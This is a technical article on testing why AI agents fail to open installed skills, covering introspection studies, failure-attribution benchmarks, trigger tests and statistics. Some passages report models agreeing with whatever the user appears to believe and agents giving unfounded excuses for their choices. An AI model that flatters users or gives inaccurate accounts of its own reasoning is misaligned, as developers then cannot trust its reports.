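*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no such advantage. The study asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave to the same text. If the models could consult their own knowledge, each model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's, but they didn't. Both results can be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues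 did not. An agent in ordinary use is closer to the models that Song and colleagues tested.

To answer "What would have made you open it?", a model has to find its own decision boundary, the point at which a small change in the input would change its choice. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested this ability in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) by having models make a decision about a case, then edit the case so that the decision would change. When the models weren't asked to keep their edits small, the edits usually changed the decision but altered far more of the case than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the models usually changed too little, and the decision stayed the same.

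An agent that suggests a new description may likewise propose a complete rewrite that works without showing which part mattered, or a single added word that does nothing. If the expenses agent says it would have opened the skill had the description mentioned Zurich, the author can test that edit, but shouldn't assume that it is just large enough to change the agent's decision.

### Finding the mistake in a log

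An agent's log contains facts that its one-sentence explanation leaves out, so a developer might have a model read the whole log instead. Superpowers added a skill for this, diagnosing-superpowers, in September 2026. A user can ask what went wrong in the current session or an earlier one, including why a skill didn't load. The agent reads the transcripts on disk and cites a file and line for every finding. The user can then check that an event happened, but the citation can't show that it caused the problem. The release notes give no figures for how accurate the diagnoses are.

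*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured failure attribution, or how well models find mistakes in logs. Its benchmark, Who and When, contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

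Those tests used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer methods do better. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers 115 failed runs from several kinds of task. Its software turns the rules for a task into checks, applies them at each step and gives a judge model a list of violations with supporting evidence. This raised accuracy at locating the critical step by 23.6 percentage points over simply prompting a model. Part of the diagnosis therefore comes from explicit checks rather than the model's impression of the log.

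This approach is hard to apply to a skipped skill. If the company rejects the Zurich claim over its exchange rate, the decisive step might be the first turn, when the agent could have opened the skill, or the later turn, when it calculated the amount. Correcting either turn would have prevented the rejection. A model that picks the first turn has identified where the agent could have acted differently, but not whether it skipped the skill because of a weak description, a missing instruction or chance. In the brainstorming case, a model that read only the log would probably have missed the broken hook, because the log showed no error.

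### Letting a score decide

A wrong diagnosis can still lead to a useful change, provided that someone discards the changes that don't work. GEPA, from *GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), improves prompts this way:

1. The software runs the current prompt on a few examples and records what happened, along with scores and any error messages.
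2. A language model reads this record, suggests what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. The software runs the new prompt on the same examples and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
4. It scores the surviving prompts on a larger set of examples, and keeps prompts that do best on different examples as starting points for more changes.

GEPA outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model itself, by up to about 20 percentage points, with as few as one thirty-fifth as many runs. The written diagnoses evidently helped the search, because each one could turn a handful of failures into a specific edit. But selection tests only whether the edit works, not whether the diagnosis behind it is correct. Suppose the model concludes that the expenses description lacks the word "receipts", and adds that word and a stronger instruction. If the trigger rate rises, the stronger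 instruction may account for the whole increase.

Vincent used a similar method to make Superpowers faster and cheaper. He had Fable, an Anthropic model, run 25 experiments overnight and write down a prediction before each one. Some ideas failed. Limiting the coordinating agent's reasoning was supposed to save tokens, but the number of turns rose from 92 to 138 and the output doubled. Fable also found three errors in its own measurements, one of which had made a 41% saving look like 74%.

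By the end of the work, builds in the team's tests took about half as long and used 60% fewer tokens. The work wasn't about whether skills opened, but it shows that a model can propose useful changes to an agent's instructions and that its wrong guesses can be caught by measuring the results.

Agent Skills recommends the same approach for skill descriptions. The skill's author writes about 20 requests, roughly half of which should trigger the skill. The others include near misses that share its vocabulary but need something else. The author uses about 60% of the requests to revise the description and holds back the rest for validation. The model proposing changes gets only the failures from the first group. After about five rounds, the author keeps the description with the best validation score, then tries it on five to ten new requests.

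The final check matters because the validation set has only about eight requests. Suppose five descriptions are equally good and each has a 70% chance of passing any given request. If the results are independent, the best of the five will pass at least seven of the eight about 77% of the time. The winner's validation score therefore tends to overstate its true pass rate, and new requests give a fairer score.

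### How to ask

Questions about why a model skipped a skill often assume a cause. "How could the skill have been written differently?" assumes that the wording was at fault, so the answer will probably be about wording. The Superpowers testing guide allows for the reply that the skill was clear and the agent chose to ignore it, and concludes that documentation is then not the problem. But that conclusion relies on another self-explanation. The guide also counts a revision as successful partly when the agent acknowledges that the new text addresses its earlier excuse. The agent's choice of the correct option is much better evidence, since models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

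To detect such agreement, the employee could try competing theories in separate copies of the conversation, asking in one whether the claim had looked too simple and in another whether the description had been too vague. If the model says yes to both, she has learned little about the cause. Asking for several possible causes, with evidence from the transcript for each, at least avoids suggesting one to the model.

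Asking the same neutral question in separate copies can also show how unstable the answer is. If six out of ten replies cite the simplicity of the claim, three the description and one the instructions, any single reply would have made the answer look more certain than it is. Ten identical replies wouldn't prove the reason correct, because every copy has the same gaps in its context. With the broken hook, all ten could have given the same plausible but incomplete reason.

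A new instance of the model may diagnose why a skill was skipped as well as the original could, depending on what text it receives. A language model has no memory of a run beyond its context. If the software restores exactly the same text, including any hidden reasoning, the same model will compute practically the same activations, so the new instance is in the same position as the original. If the user instead pastes the log into a new conversation, different text comes before it and the activations change. The new instance may then lack whatever limited access the original had to traces of its earlier processing.

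That loss may be small, since explanations written by other models are nearly as useful for predicting a model's behaviour as the model's own. A fresh instance also has the advantage of not having given an excuse or heard the user's theory. Anthropic's skill-creator uses this kind of separation in its tests. Each run starts in a clean context, and the agents that compare two versions of a skill don't know which is which. But a saved transcript may leave out the system prompt or the list of skills, in which case a fresh instance that reads only the transcript can't tell whether the original ever saw the expenses skill.

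## How can the cause be found without relying on the model's word?

A developer can find the cause by changing one suspected factor at a time, running the same request many times, and counting how often the agent opens the skill. The model's explanation can suggest what to change first, but it doesn't always. In *claude code skills dont auto activate*, Spence describes asking Claude Code why it hadn't used a research skill in its list and getting the reply "Oh yeah, sorry about that."

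### Six comparisons

| Step | What to do | What the result separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect the exact text the harness sent | An entry that never arrived from a choice the model made |
| 2 | Repeat the unchanged request | An occasional miss from a regular one |
| 3 | Ask the model only to choose skills from the same list | Not recognising the skill from not opening it |
| 4 | Remove or mask the other skills | Interference from the list from a problem with the skill or request |
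| 5 | Rewrite only the description | Poor wording from other causes |
| 6 | Supply the skill's text and compare success with and without it | An omission that mattered from a harmless one |

The order of the steps matters because an early result can make later steps pointless. If the harness cut off the description, for example, there is no reason to test new wording until the whole description reaches the model.

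The inspection should cover the tool that opens skills as well as the skill's own entry. Han and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini models out of *SKILL-USE* because the software that relayed requests to them renamed or dropped fields in this tool, so the models couldn't call it. If the study had simply counted how often each model opened a skill, the Gemini models would have seemed to ignore skills. A quick check is to ask the agent in plain words to open the expenses skill. Typing /expense-claims in Claude Code is a weaker check, because the harness then inserts the skill's text and the model doesn't have to call the tool.

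For the third step, the prompt should let the model answer that no skill is relevant, as Liu and colleagues' prompt did. The developer should also try requests unrelated to expenses, since a model that names expense-claims every time isn't recognising when the skill is relevant.

Removing the other skills is easy, but it eliminates the irrelevant descriptions and shortens the list at the same time, and the harness may then include text it had dropped to save space. Masking keeps the length roughly constant but requires control over what the harness sends, so it makes sense to try removal first and mask only if removal helps.

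Sometimes a few skills cause a failure. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a shopping task that GPT-5.1 failed both with no skills and with the full library. The model succeeded when the researchers' software hid two irrelevant skills, one about Spotify and one about checking for side effects. The software chose which skills to hide based on how much they had hurt performance on similar tasks. When it hid any skills, it hid an average of 5.5, about 5% of the library. A single success could be luck, so a developer who suspects a particular skill should repeat the runs with and without it.

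When rewriting the description, the developer should leave the skill's name, its instructions and the rest of the list unchanged, then check the context again for the new wording.

### Did skipping the skill matter?

The sixth step is to run the agent under three conditions: without the skill, with the skill available to open if the agent chooses, and with the skill's full text already in the context. If the agent does equally well without the skill, leaving it closed was harmless. Some skills make results worse.

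If the agent still fails when given the skill's text, the developer should check whether it followed the instructions before blaming the skill. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which an agent had opened the right skill and paired each with a run of the same task and model without skills. Skills improved task completion on average only when the agent scored above about 0.5 out of 1 for following them. Below that, the agent did worse than with no skill. Part of this pattern may arise because a run that goes wrong for any reason is likely to score badly on both measures.

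The right measure of success depends on the skill. Anthropic distinguishes skills that give Claude an ability it lacks from skills that make it follow a team's own process. A skill of the first type may no longer be necessary if a new model passes the tests without it. The expenses skill is of the second type, so its test has to check that the model used the company's exchange rate, as well as checking the totals.

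### Trigger tests

A trigger test measures whether an agent opens a skill for the right requests and leaves it closed for others. Agent Skills recommends varying the requests that should trigger the skill. Some should be formal and others casual or misspelled, some should name the subject and others only describe the need, and some should bury the relevant step in a longer job.

The Svelte test shows why this variety matters. According to *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*, Claude opened the right skill almost every time when the request contained a distinctive term such as "$state". The rate fell to about 20% to 40% for general phrasing, such as a question about how form actions work, and to nearly zero for indirect requests like "My component re-renders too much". These groups come from only 22 prompts, so the percentages are rough. Still, a test with only distinctive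 terms in its requests would have missed the problem.

The requests that shouldn't trigger the skill are most useful when they are near misses. For a skill that analyses CSV data files, Agent Skills suggests a request to update formulas in an Excel budget. For the expenses skill, a near miss might be a request to check the exchange rate on a customer's invoice.

Han and colleagues tested six models on 53 requests that overlapped with a skill's subject but didn't need its procedure. All the models avoided the skill when the request contained a clear mismatch, such as the name of a different software framework. Most unnecessary openings came from requests for documents on the skill's subject, so these requests make better near misses than clear mismatches do. Models that followed skills well also tended to open them unnecessarily, so a high score on relevant requests is weak evidence that a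 model will leave a skill unopened when it isn't needed.

An author who writes all the requests tends to phrase them like the description. *Trigger evals*, a guide to the agent-testing tool agent-exam, recommends taking requests from real sessions or having a second person add some. It also allows model-written variants, but only as candidates for review.

Running each of the 20 requests three times takes 60 runs. A near miss passes if its trigger rate is below 0.5, the reverse of the rule for relevant requests.

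A description revised in response to failures may overfit, meaning that it suits the test requests but not new ones. Provided that the requests used for revision and those held back for validation have the same mix of relevant requests and near misses, a pass rate that rises only on the first group probably indicates overfitting. Anthropic's skill-creator automates the process. According to Anthropic's *Skill Creator*, it also helps the user evaluate the agent's work qualitatively as well as with numbers, which can reveal faults that a trigger rate doesn't measure.

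### How chance affects the count

In a small number of runs, an agent may not open a working skill, just by chance. If it opens a skill in half of all runs, there is a 12.5% chance (0.5³) that it won't open it in any of three runs. By default, agent-exam runs each request once, which according to its guide can miss a skill that triggers nine times out of ten.

Chance can also hide unnecessary openings. Suppose an agent wrongly opens the expenses skill in 30% of runs on a near miss. The request passes if the agent opens the skill at most once in three runs, so it would pass about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.3 × 0.7²).

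Results also vary when nothing has changed. In the Svelte test, one set-up triggered the right skill on 12 of 22 prompts in the first round and 9 in the second. If a developer had edited a description between the rounds, they could easily have blamed the edit for the drop.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An employee's agent has a few hundred skills installed and often prepares the Zurich claim without opening the expenses skill. The developer confirms that the skill's complete description reaches the model, then runs the same request 20 times in each of three conditions.

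| Condition | Runs that opened the skill | Trigger rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| Description rewritten | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| Other skills masked, original description | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |

The interval gives a range of true trigger rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The Wilson formula is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

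Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Wilson's formula works better than the usual textbook one when n is small. If the agent never opened the skill in 20 runs, the textbook formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 16%, so the agent may still open the skill occasionally.

Masking raised the trigger rate by 45 percentage points (95% interval about 14 to 66, from combining the two Wilson intervals). If masking had no effect, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The skill's description was the same in both conditions and the list was about the same length, so the text of the other entries probably lowered the trigger rate.

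This supports interference but doesn't show how it works, since the expenses skill may have been easier to spot among placeholders. The agent also didn't open the skill in 7 of the 20 masked runs, so interference is unlikely to be the only cause.

The rate was 10 points higher with the rewrite, but the 95% range for the rewrite's effect runs from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of about 35. If the rewrite had no effect, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would still occur about 72% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show whether the wording matters. The developer would need about 290 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%.

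### Checking the agent's explanation

Suppose the agent had blamed one of the original failures on an unclear description. An author who believed this might have rewritten the description, seen the count rise from 4 to 6, and reported a 50% improvement.

The masked condition kept the description's original wording, and the agent opened the skill in 13 of 20 runs. If the description were too unclear for the model to use, the trigger rate should have stayed low. The explanation is therefore wrong about the main problem, at least for this request.

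A weaker version could still be true, in which the description may be clear on its own but too similar to others in a long list. To test this, the developer could write a description that stresses what sets the expenses skill apart, leave the other skills visible, and use many more runs. The developer could also ask the model only to choose skills, without doing the task. If it reliably picked the expenses skill from the full list by its original description, even the weaker version would be hard to defend.

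### Limits of the method

Changes can interact, so testing each one alone may mislead. A better description might do nothing in a crowded list but help a lot in a short one. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, for instance, masking the other skills' names and locations together raised recall only slightly more than masking the locations alone. In the expenses example, the developer could also test the rewrite and the masking together to see whether the rewrite helps more when the other skills are hidden.

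The test software can also suppress triggering or fail to count it. *Skills do not auto-trigger via natural language (works in GUI)*, a user's bug report on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, describes a skill and prompt that worked in Cursor's graphical app but not in its command-line version. A developer who tested such a skill only from the command line might see no improvement however they rewrote it.

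The sample script in Agent Skills counts a skill as triggered only if the agent calls Claude Code's dedicated Skill tool. It would report a trigger rate of zero if used unchanged with an agent that opens skills by reading SKILL.md. Liu and colleagues counted both ways of opening a skill. A test can also miss skill use by ending a run too early. When agent-exam tests a near miss, it ends the run as soon as the agent uses an ordinary tool, apart from file reading in Claude Code, so it can't detect whether the agent would have opened the skill unnecessarily later.

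To check for faults in the test software, the developer can include a skill and a request that reliably work together in ordinary use. If that pair also scores zero, the fault is probably in the software.

Twenty runs of one request also provide evidence about only that request. The Zurich result might not hold for a claim about a train ticket, and running the Zurich request another hundred times wouldn't show whether it does. To learn about expense claims in general, the developer needs more requests as well as more runs.

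A diagnosis may not carry over to another harness or model. Han and colleagues compared each model's scores for opening and following skills on the same tasks in Claude Code and Codex. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 0.28 for Kimi K2.6, so Kimi's low scores in one harness were a poor guide to where it would score badly in the other. Anthropic recommends rerunning a skill's tests when the model changes, since the skill may behave differently. The developer should record the model, the harness version and the list of installed skills with each result, because any of them could explain a later change in the trigger rate.
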